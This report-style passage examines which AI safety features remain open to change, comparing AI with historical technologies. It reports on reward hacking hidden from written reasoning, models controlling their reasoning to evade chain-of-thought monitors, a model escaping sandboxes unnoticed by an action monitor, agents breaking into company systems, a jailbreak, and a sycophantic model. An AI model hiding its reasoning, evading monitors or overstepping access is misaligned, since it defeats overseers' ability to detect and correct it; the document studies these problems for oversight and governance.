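The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases where people turned down a technology that would have been very valuable, and its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of them. Geoengineering here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The values in the table come from the group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

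| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Main source of resistance | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | 1–10 trillion dollars a year by mid-century | Climate scientists and campaigners | Nobody uses it at scale, but Britain funded outdoor experiments in 2025 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | 1–10 billion dollars a year | Local opposition that became national | Germany closed its last reactors in 2023; Belgium repealed its phase-out in 2025 |
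| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | 1–10 trillion dollars in total | Ethics boards | Never complete: researchers ran at least 60 trials for other diseases from 1970 to 2018 |

These cases show how much influence a small group can have early on. Climate scientists treated geoengineering research as nearly taboo until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke with that view. Within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Resistance to a technology can also sustain itself. When countries build fewer reactors, engineers learn less about building them cheaply, so reactors stay expensive and buyers have another reason to avoid them. AI Impacts also blames safety oversight for a tenfold increase in American reactor construction costs, a much larger effect than the detailed research on containment buildings supports.

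In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers look for cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then choose a promising example of resistance. This is a sensible way to find out whether resistance is possible and how it works, but it cannot show that resistance is common. AI Impacts had investigated only these three cases by October 2023.

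AI Impacts acknowledges the biggest weakness, which is that nobody knows who could have captured all this value. If one country cools the planet, its neighbours get much of the benefit for free. Pfizer would not have sold many more vaccines by finishing two months sooner. The ethics boards would have taken the blame if a volunteer had died but received little credit if the trial had saved lives. Replacing coal with nuclear power might save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year, but that is well under one percent of national output.

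Holding back did not allow a rival to overtake in any of the three cases. This fits Dafoe's argument, because his mechanism works only when the adopter gains at others' expense. Many technologies don't meet that condition, which leaves society a lot of room to choose. But AI Impacts expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than they could have captured the value of geoengineering or nuclear power.

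### Does early influence last?

Even if a society can choose freely, its decision may make no difference a century later. The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape before it cools, and describes a historical pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a review on the academic blog Crooked Timber, calls these claims contentious.

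One of MacAskill's examples is the United States Constitution, which delegates wrote in 116 days. Americans amended it eleven times in its first six years but only once in the past fifty. The pattern is less tidy than those numbers suggest, because ten of the eleven early amendments passed as a single package, and three of the most important came between 1865 and 1870, after a civil war. A system that has settled can become open to change again, as the American electricity system did in the 1970s.

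Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, took the opposite view in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018). He thought an Englishman in 1780 probably couldn't have done very much to make industrialisation go well in ways that would still matter today. He had the same doubt about people who worked early on steam or electricity. In his view, an important period offers leverage only if more than one outcome is possible, the outcome will last, and someone can tell in advance whether it will be good. He could think of few human decisions, other than those about major religions, that had lasted for many centuries.

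His standard is much stricter than the one this report applies to bicycles and reactors, which counts influence that lasts a few decades. Judged over decades, the earlier cases support his point about foresight more than his point about persistence. The railway gauge and Japan's two frequencies have lasted well over a century, but nobody chose them with the later consequences in mind.

One exception is Samuel Insull's 1898 plan for state regulation of private electricity companies, which did roughly what he wanted until the 1970s. It shows that an individual early in the history of electricity could have a lasting and foreseeable effect, although Insull's chief concern was the good of the companies. Campaigners for city-owned electricity also got what they wanted for decades, in Scandinavia and elsewhere.

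In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that MacAskill confuses two ways in which a society's values might stop changing, a criticism that bears directly on Dafoe's account too. One power might take over the world and prevent any departure from its wishes, or decentralised competition might gradually make the "fittest" values the most common. Early choices matter enormously in the first case but may hardly matter in the second, because competition could lead to the same result from many starting points.

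MacAskill has since answered the objection that the effects of early choices wash out over time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his summary of a 2025 paper, lists developments that could make those effects last, including a global concentration of power and institutions enforced by artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of what people can do. He says he is not very confident that these developments will happen. Several of them would remove the rivals that have so far undone early choices. Tokugawa Japan's policy ended because foreign ships could arrive, and a single world power would face no such ships. So although competition may limit a society's freedom to choose, it also keeps bad choices from lasting as long.

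### What happens if every capability arrives eventually?

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed what sounds like an even stronger limit on choice, the *Technological Completion Conjecture*. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom argues that if researchers neglect one route, general progress will at some point make it so easy that a tiny effort succeeds.

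Bostrom gives two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people tried, or people might be able to develop a technology and simply never do so. The examples of restraint collected by Maas and AI Impacts cannot settle whether the conjecture is true, because it has no deadline. People may still develop a technology after avoiding it for 250 years. For the same reason, the conjecture is little help with any decision that people face now.

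The conjecture also concerns capabilities, not designs. Several kinds of reactor can generate electricity by splitting atoms, so the conjecture would be equally true whether light-water or heavy-water reactors had won. A society that has a capability may also use it in different ways, or not use it at all. Bostrom says the consequences may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and customs around them, people's choices, and luck.

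The order in which technologies arrive matters most for safeguards. Dafoe's example is the seatbelt, which did not depend on technology from the car, so inventors could have had it ready when cars began to spread instead of decades later. Similarly, a vaccine developed before an outbreak is ready when it is needed. Neither requires stopping the more dangerous development, so a society can have safeguards ready earlier even if competition has already determined what will eventually exist.

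Dafoe warns that this is harder than it sounds, because someone has to identify a feasible technology that nobody else is about to develop and then predict its effects correctly. Companies may also develop a safeguard themselves once they need it. Researchers concerned about safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI models on people's judgements of their answers. Dafoe suggests that without them it might have arrived anyway about two years later, because developers needed something like it to make their products useful. He therefore recommends working on safeguards that the market would not produce in time, such as ways to detect an AI system that hides its aims from the people testing it.

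## Which safety features of frontier AI can still be shaped?

A safeguard that researchers develop early, as Dafoe recommends, is useful only if companies can still adopt it when it is ready. Some of the differences between AI and bicycles, grids and reactors lengthen the time companies have to do this, and others shorten it.

Companies run most frontier models on their own computers, so they can change a model for every customer at once, whereas Soviet engineers had to refit each RBMK reactor separately. A safeguard invented next year can therefore still be added to models already in use, which gives society more time to influence them. But a company can remove a safeguard just as quickly without outsiders noticing, and no reactor owner could have removed a containment building that way.

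A generation of models lasts only months, which favors people who can act that quickly over those who need years. Each new generation gives its developer another chance to choose a different design or training method, whereas the reactors France chose in 1969 committed the country for half a century. But legislatures can't keep up with such short generations. *The closing window for AI governance*, an analysis by the European think tank CFG, notes that the EU's AI Act took over three years to pass. It also cites estimates that the computing power used for training grows four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms make that power go about three times as far each year. If both rates held for three years, a law would take effect on models trained with the equivalent of roughly 1,700 to 3,400 times as much computing power as when its drafting began.

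Only a few firms make the main decisions. Six companies have signed the American government's accord on AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They should find it easier to agree on a standard than London's 65 electricity utilities would have. Customers have less influence than cyclists had, because they notice whether a model is fast or clever, but most cannot tell whether its developer could detect misconduct.

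Much of the work is also secret. When a news site reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had changed the internal design of its newest model, researchers argued about it on social media with almost no facts. The policy analyst Dean Ball compared this to arguing about a company's finances without audited accounts. Secrecy also kept outsiders away from reactor design, although commercial secrets about AI seem to leak sooner than military secrets about reactors did.

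The last difference, which has no historical parallel, is that AI systems increasingly do the work of developing AI. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects them to drive more of it over the next few years. Automation could also speed up safety research if companies direct it there, but it leaves less time to react and fewer engineers in a position to object. By contrast, the coolant for the wartime reactors was chosen through an argument between people, any of whom could have raised a safety concern.

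Companies can still change their AI systems easily because they can update existing models and soon replace them with new ones. But secrecy and automation make it harder for outsiders to know which changes to ask for, or when.

How open a safety feature remains to change depends on whether rival designs are still in use, as sprung frames and air tyres were in 1890, and whether groups still disagree about the problem. It also depends on how fast the cost of switching is rising and whether anyone can impose a change, as Congress did on the electricity utilities in 1978. These conditions differ a good deal from one feature to the next.

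### Why visible reasoning helps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the term *monitorability* for how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the evidence can include a system's actions, its outputs and anything else an overseer can examine. Companies now commonly use one AI model to monitor another, often by checking its visible reasoning as well as its actions.

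Visible reasoning is informative because of how current models work. A model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and computes each token in a fixed number of layers. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) adds that models at that time had trouble leaving information out of their reasoning even when researchers told them to.

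Developers can also reward a model only for its final result and ignore the reasoning that led there, so that training does not directly reward the model for hiding anything in its reasoning. Pachocki says that OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first model of this kind, mainly because letting customers read it would have created pressure to train it to look good. OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

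In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning could be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. The following summer, OpenAI's agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning to work out what had happened.

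### The warning of 2025

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called chain-of-thought monitoring a new and fragile opportunity. They admitted that it would miss some misbehaviour, recommended using it alongside other methods, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. They came from competing companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 1957, by contrast, each reactor company's expert argued for the fuel his employer used.

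Korbak's talk describes four ways the opportunity could end. Long training might make the reasoning drift from ordinary English. Developers might train the reasoning itself to look good, or put pressure on it indirectly while training something else. Or they might adopt a design that does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

The best evidence about direct pressure comes from Google. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the company's safety document for its Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run that was not part of any product. The training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Signs of *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, rose by 26 percent, while words associated with it in the reasoning fell by 61 percent. The share of hacks missing from the reasoning rose from 11.2 percent at the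 start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

The second run makes this more convincing than a simple before-and-after measurement, but one small experiment cannot establish how large the effect would be in a frontier model. The result is also mildly encouraging, because developers can choose not to train a model this way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treated the matter as one of choice. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (January 2026) warned that future development decisions could easily destroy the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, and recommended that companies publish standard tests of it.

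### What researchers measured in late 2026

By the end of 2026 the decline had begun, and careful training alone did not seem enough to prevent it. One measure is how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model that AISI tested could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. AISI cautioned when Astra was released that the model might have seen some of the test problems in training, so the true increase may be smaller.

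Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI found that they had surprisingly little control, which it considered good news because such models should be less able to disguise their reasoning. More training after the initial stage even seemed to reduce the ability. Six months later, these findings did not hold in the company's tests of Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes the *system card*, OpenAI's report on those tests. In reasoning of about a thousand tokens, Astra followed instructions about what to write in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Its control also increased during the later stage of training.

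AISI found the same general trend, but recent models still had difficulty keeping up this control through tens of thousands of words. The researchers had told the models to exercise this control, so the tests measure their ability to do it but not how often they do it in ordinary work.

If visible reasoning becomes less useful, the obvious substitute is to watch what a system does. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports a test of this approach. Researchers told models to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a system can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed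 in about 16 percent of the total. The test version lacked its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to monitoring actions alone, which worked better on Astra than on earlier models. AISI tested different models and tasks, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. But AISI's result makes it unwise to assume that monitoring actions will make up for any loss in what visible reasoning reveals.

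AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight*, based on 25 expert interviews and other research, that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without effective action. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties they tracked had weakened, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

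### Is general progress to blame?

Companies can avoid any design choices that make reasoning less informative. But if reasoning becomes less informative because models are becoming more capable in general, preventing that could mean giving up progress that every company is competing to make.

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang and colleagues found that models could do more without written reasoning if they had certain changes to their internal design or lower *perplexity*, meaning they predicted text better after their initial training. Later training by trial and reward, or on text written by other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these two abilities are imperfect substitutes for monitorability itself, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor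 through their reasoning as companies scale them up.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also finds a strong link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning, and asks every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that progress explains much of the decline, but argues that Astra's is too large for the earlier trend to account for. That argument would be stronger if AI abilities usually improved in straight lines. Still, in September OpenAI's researchers were themselves looking for the cause of Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The essay also makes the sensible point that everyone should hope OpenAI made a mistake, because the company could correct a mistake.

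The design change that attracted the most attention was *recurrent depth*, in which a model passes the same text through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. This lets it carry out more steps without writing them down. Researchers had known about the technique for years. Pachocki says that the longest chain of calculation behind each of Astra's tokens is within a factor of two of that in GPT-4, a 2023 model, and that the decline in monitorability had other causes.

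Some critics who had feared much worse were relieved, but they still worry about what comes next. The researcher Alex Mallen argues that companies that continue in this direction could end up with models that reason privately for any length of time. Groups of agents might then exchange messages in the same unreadable form because it was more efficient, and going back to ordinary language would be very expensive. As in Arthur's model, the switch would cost more the longer companies waited. In late 2026 the leading models still depended on written reasoning for their hardest work, so companies could probably still agree to keep it.

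### Repairing it, and requiring it

Part of the damage may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. The method needs no monitor and no examples labelled by people, so it avoids rewarding reasoning that merely looks innocent. The researchers deliberately made the reasoning of three models less informative, each in a different way, and the extra training improved monitoring of all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been deliberately degraded.

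These were experimental models, so the method may work less well on a frontier system. The method also addresses only some of the causes. Extra training may make written reasoning more informative, but a model will still not need to write out its reasoning for problems it can solve without doing so. Pachocki suggests combining visible reasoning with monitors that examine a model's internal calculations directly.

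OpenAI, its competitors' researchers and its critics largely agree that losing visible reasoning would be bad. The problem is therefore more like the railway gauge than the air tyre, because people who already agree still need a way to act together. If one company alone gave up a more efficient design, it would bear the loss, while its competitors would share the benefit of safer AI.

Several bodies could coordinate them, but so far none has set a limit. OpenAI has promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain point without new evidence of safety, but the system card does not define that point. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to the reasoning and publish four indicators of its quality and usefulness. Its audit found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each left out at least one of the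 four. Under a European code of practice, reports on monitorability are filed with the EU's AI Office (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

The American accord commits its six signatories to hiring outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to having minimum internal standards by the end of January. The promises are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Pachocki wants governments to require minimum safety standards, and the legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter argue in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that companies should not make AI more capable by making it harder to scrutinise. A government that wanted to impose a limit would find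 unusually little opposition in principle, but it would first need a measurement that everyone trusted.

### A model's character and written principles

Developers also try to give a model a stable character. Anthropic describes how its Claude models should act, and why, in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a comparable specification. The companies can easily revise these documents, but it is much less certain how far the text affects a model's behaviour in new situations.

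Pachocki describes two main methods of training a model to follow principles, and a weakness in each. Developers can reward behaviour that fits the principles, which works well on average but may fail in situations that training did not cover. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, the agents broke into computers but still obeyed a rule against manipulating people. Developers can instead build on good examples in the text a model learns from, but later training on very hard goals may teach the model to bend its principles to achieve those goals.

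Anthropic's evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a rather different task. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score but made no difference in separate audits. In December, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly" and frequently changes behaviour only in narrow contexts.

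Both can be true, because some kinds of training may carry over well while the usual ones do not. Developers therefore have a specific choice between teaching a model reasons and teaching it answers to a test. This feature is among the most open to shaping, but almost entirely by the companies. Outsiders can criticise the published principles, but the training data used to put them into practice remain private.

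Character training also depends on visible reasoning. Pachocki considers the ability to check whether alignment methods work arguably more important than the methods themselves, and OpenAI has relied on visible reasoning for those checks. If reasoning is no longer visible, companies will still be able to change a model's character but will find it harder to tell whether they have. Automated research could further reduce people's influence if AI systems chose the training data for their successors.

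### How agents connect and identify themselves

An *agent protocol* is a common format that lets agents use other software or exchange messages. Protocols, like railway gauges, have increasing returns.

Standards for basic connections settled quickly. Anthropic introduced its Model Context Protocol for connecting models to tools in November 2024. OpenAI and Google adopted it within about six months, and in December 2025 Anthropic gave it to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation, which maintains shared software. Google had already given the Linux Foundation a separate protocol for communication between agents. Replacing either protocol would now require changes to a lot of software owned by others, although a gateway program could translate between formats, much as the rotary converter linked alternating and direct current.

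The first version of Anthropic's protocol had no standard way for a remote service to check whether an agent had permission to use it. Developers added this safeguard in March 2025 but left it optional. Adding it took little work because the protocol was only four months old.

How agents should identify themselves is a more open question. A shop or a bank might want proof of which person or company an agent represents, and investigators might want a record that connects its actions to somebody responsible. Privacy advocates have reason to worry that the same record could be used to track people. In February 2026 the American standards agency NIST asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do. Large buyers and payment companies could settle the question before any government does, by refusing to deal with agents that do not identify themselves.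 Once agents do most of their business without identification, requiring it will disrupt services that people rely on.

### Safety mechanisms in chips

Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, most of them designed by one company, Nvidia. Governments can see large data centres in satellite images, but not what kind of model a company is training inside. CFG treats this inability to verify training as a basic obstacle to international agreements. A mechanism in each chip might help by confirming the chip's location, or by proving some facts about a training run without revealing the rest.

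Groups still disagree about what such a mechanism would be, which Pinch and Bijker would call interpretive flexibility. Some American legislators see it as a way to stop smuggling, while researchers see it as a way to verify a future treaty. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" (hidden means of access). The company replied that its chips had none, and argued that a built-in "kill switch" would give attackers a permanent weakness to exploit. Still, by December 2025 Nvidia had developed software that customers could install to confirm a chip's location.

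Nobody can change a chip's hardware after it is made, though software updates can add some functions. But existing chips matter less than existing railways or reactors did, because the number of chips is growing so fast. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips carried a security mechanism, older chips would provide only a quarter of the total after two years. The mechanism has to be ready first, though, and chip designers need years to develop and test new security hardware, so research has to begin well before a government wants to require it.

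The American government can make a safety mechanism in chips a condition of export, and a handful of companies could implement it. But if the government presses too hard, other countries might develop their own chips without the mechanism. The mechanism therefore depends on customers' trust as well as on the law.

### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the least reversible decision, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone with a copy can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

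Companies can decide again with each new model whether to release its weights, and they still disagree about it. CFG acknowledges that open weights spread innovation beyond a few firms but could also give people dangerous abilities faster than defenders can prepare. Open weights also help safety research. For example, OpenAI's March study of control over reasoning used two families of open-weight models to examine the effect of model size. Outsiders cannot study Astra operating without written reasoning in the same way, because OpenAI does not offer that mode to the public.

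Some safeguards can keep working after a model's weights are published if developers build them in early enough. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the data before training began. The resulting models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge much better than models with safeguards added at the end of training. The filtered models could still use such information if somebody included it in a question, so the method needs to be combined with other protections.

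Keeping a model's weights private preserves a choice, because the company can still publish them later. As in the earlier calculation about switching costs, this is a reason to wait when the model's abilities are poorly understood. But one country's restraint does not bind developers elsewhere. Once a capable model is public, governments can still influence the defences against its misuse, such as the security of computer networks or checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

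### Do early choices about AI last?

People who call for early action often cite older technologies. An expert group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It draws one of its main lessons from the internet, arguing that early technical and policy decisions put a technology on a path that later governments find hard to leave. The internet's first engineers were connecting researchers who mostly trusted one another, so security was not their main concern. The report also uses the history of tobacco and fossil fuels to argue for disclosure and independent checks, since companies in both industries had known about harms that the public did not.

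The internet supports the claim about timing fairly well, although retrofits eventually worked. A method of encrypting web traffic appeared in the mid-1990s, but it took until about 2017 for more than half of page visits to use it. AI companies can update their models much faster. The comparison fits agent protocols better than a model's character, which companies can reshape with each new generation.

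Other people fear that early rules will lock in the wrong approach. CFG argues that the chance to shape AI is closing quickly, but also that the AI Act may be premature. The law will be difficult to amend and could commit institutions to an approach that does not suit how AI develops. David's "blind giants" faced the same problem, which the evidence dilemma describes for AI.

Visible reasoning is a good test of this objection. If a government had acted on the July 2025 warning by requiring every model to write down its reasoning, Astra would have complied while relying on that reasoning less than any earlier OpenAI model. A ban on recurrent depth would have made little difference if OpenAI is right about the causes, and might have prevented a harmless use of the technique. Like the 1934 cycling rule, the ban would have defined acceptable machines by one measurement, regardless of what that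 measurement was meant to achieve.

A requirement to test monitorability and publish the results would have stayed useful for longer. The results would have shown the decline from one model to the next, whatever its cause, and given governments a basis for setting a limit later. So the objection is strong against rules that specify a design but much weaker against rules that require evidence. Even a reporting rule can require the wrong measurement, as the March 2026 results suggest, so someone would need the authority to revise it every few months.

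The table shows the status of each feature in late 2026. The judgements about what would settle a feature's design are inferences from the earlier cases.

| Feature | Present state | What would close it | Who could still change it | Could it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reasoning | Still useful but weakening; wide agreement that it matters | Models that do hard work without writing, and products built around them | Leading developers acting together; governments that set a limit | Partly, through further training; much harder if hidden reasoning becomes standard |
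| Character and written principles | Open; companies use different texts and methods, with mixed results | AI systems choosing the training of their successors; loss of the means to check results | Mainly each developer | Yes, with each new model, if the developer can detect the problem |
| Agent protocols | Basic formats largely settled | Already closing as more software depends on them | The foundations that maintain them; large software companies | Yes, but slowly; gateways would lower the cost |
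| Agent identity | Unsettled; safeguards often optional | Widespread business between unidentified agents | Standards agencies, payment companies, large buyers | Yes, at a cost that rises with use |
| Safety mechanisms in chips | Early and disputed; some location checks through software | Rival chip supplies without the mechanism; loss of customers' trust | Chip designers; governments that control exports | For new chips, yes; for chips already sold, only through software |
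| Open weights | Open for each new model, closed for those already published | Publication | The developer before release; afterwards, only those who build defences | No |

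## Who has changed the design of AI systems so far, and how?

People outside the AI companies have already changed AI products, sometimes within days. They have mostly won safeguards, and a few vetoes that lasted weeks or months. It is often hard to tell whether a company gave way to pressure or would have made the change anyway.

### The return of GPT-4o

On Thursday 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people were attached to, from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. That Sunday, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring the model back. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced its return on Tuesday 12 August, five days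 after removing it.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers and kept it available for six months. It retired the model again on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day and that newer models offered what people had missed (OpenAI, 2026). The company said the complaints had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users pick a tone such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

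The 0.1 percent figure understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because users without a subscription could not choose it and subscribers had to select it instead of the default. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so even 0.1 percent could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, although TechRadar reported fresh anger at the second retirement and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model for themselves.

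The users succeeded in 2025 because many of them paid, could cancel at once, and wanted something OpenAI could restore without building anything. They were not asking for more safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, which can lead it to agree with someone who needs to hear disagreement. Users had also objected to that style in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because people found its flattery absurd.

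### Families and the courts

Two weeks after GPT-4o returned, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged their son's plans. They blamed the model's design, including the agreeable manner that subscribers had just pressed OpenAI to keep.

OpenAI promised parental controls the same day and released them on 29 September 2025, 34 days later. A parent who links an account to a teenager's can set hours of use, switch off some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls do nothing for a teenager whose account is not linked, so OpenAI also developed software that estimates from users' behaviour whether they are under 18. It had introduced the software in most markets by late January 2026.

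Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, took longer to make a bigger change. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the case go ahead, including her claim that the app was a defective product. Such a claim lets a court examine how a company designed a product as well as what it told customers. In November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters. It agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, before any trial.

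No court ordered either company to make these changes, and the pressure did not come only from the families. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, demanded information from both companies about how their chatbots affected children, and California passed a law on companion chatbots. OpenAI would probably have added parental controls eventually, since they are common in other products. The lawsuit is still the best explanation for the timing, because OpenAI made its promise on the day the family sued.

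Unlike the villagers who threw stones at cyclists, these families had a way to raise a maker's costs, because a company that loses one such case can expect others.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The American government has used the most forceful veto so far. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone, and did so within seven hours, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

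The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws. It replied that those flaws were already known and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It had also spent weeks before the release testing the safeguards with outside groups, including the US government. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, described the order as a reversal of American policy and reported that Anthropic called it disproportionate.

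Anthropic then worked with regulators on a new *classifier*, a separate program that checks what passes through a model, to block attempts to exploit software flaws. Kanchwala describes this work as part of restoring access in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5* that the Commerce Department lifted the export controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

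There is little doubt here about who caused the shutdown, because the company opposed it and complied anyway. It is less certain that an order led to the classifier, since Anthropic often improves its filters without one. Switching off software costs far less than abandoning a finished power station, and the owner can switch it on again, so this kind of veto is easier to use and to withdraw. Austria's government could not have used Zwentendorf as leverage for three weeks.

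### What the new laws require

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) describes these powers.

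The Commission may soon use them. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's exemption for research covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (October 2026). If they are right, the Commission can act on a model only after its release, even though these agents broke into real systems before release.

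California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone further into design by requiring developers to be able to shut a model down completely. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect in January 2027.

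Most of the largest developers had published safety frameworks before either state required them, so the laws changed their practice less than it might appear. California also lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The state can therefore enforce a commitment only while the company leaves it in the framework.

Congress had three major AI proposals before it in early December 2026, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

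The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which neither of the other bills would do. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

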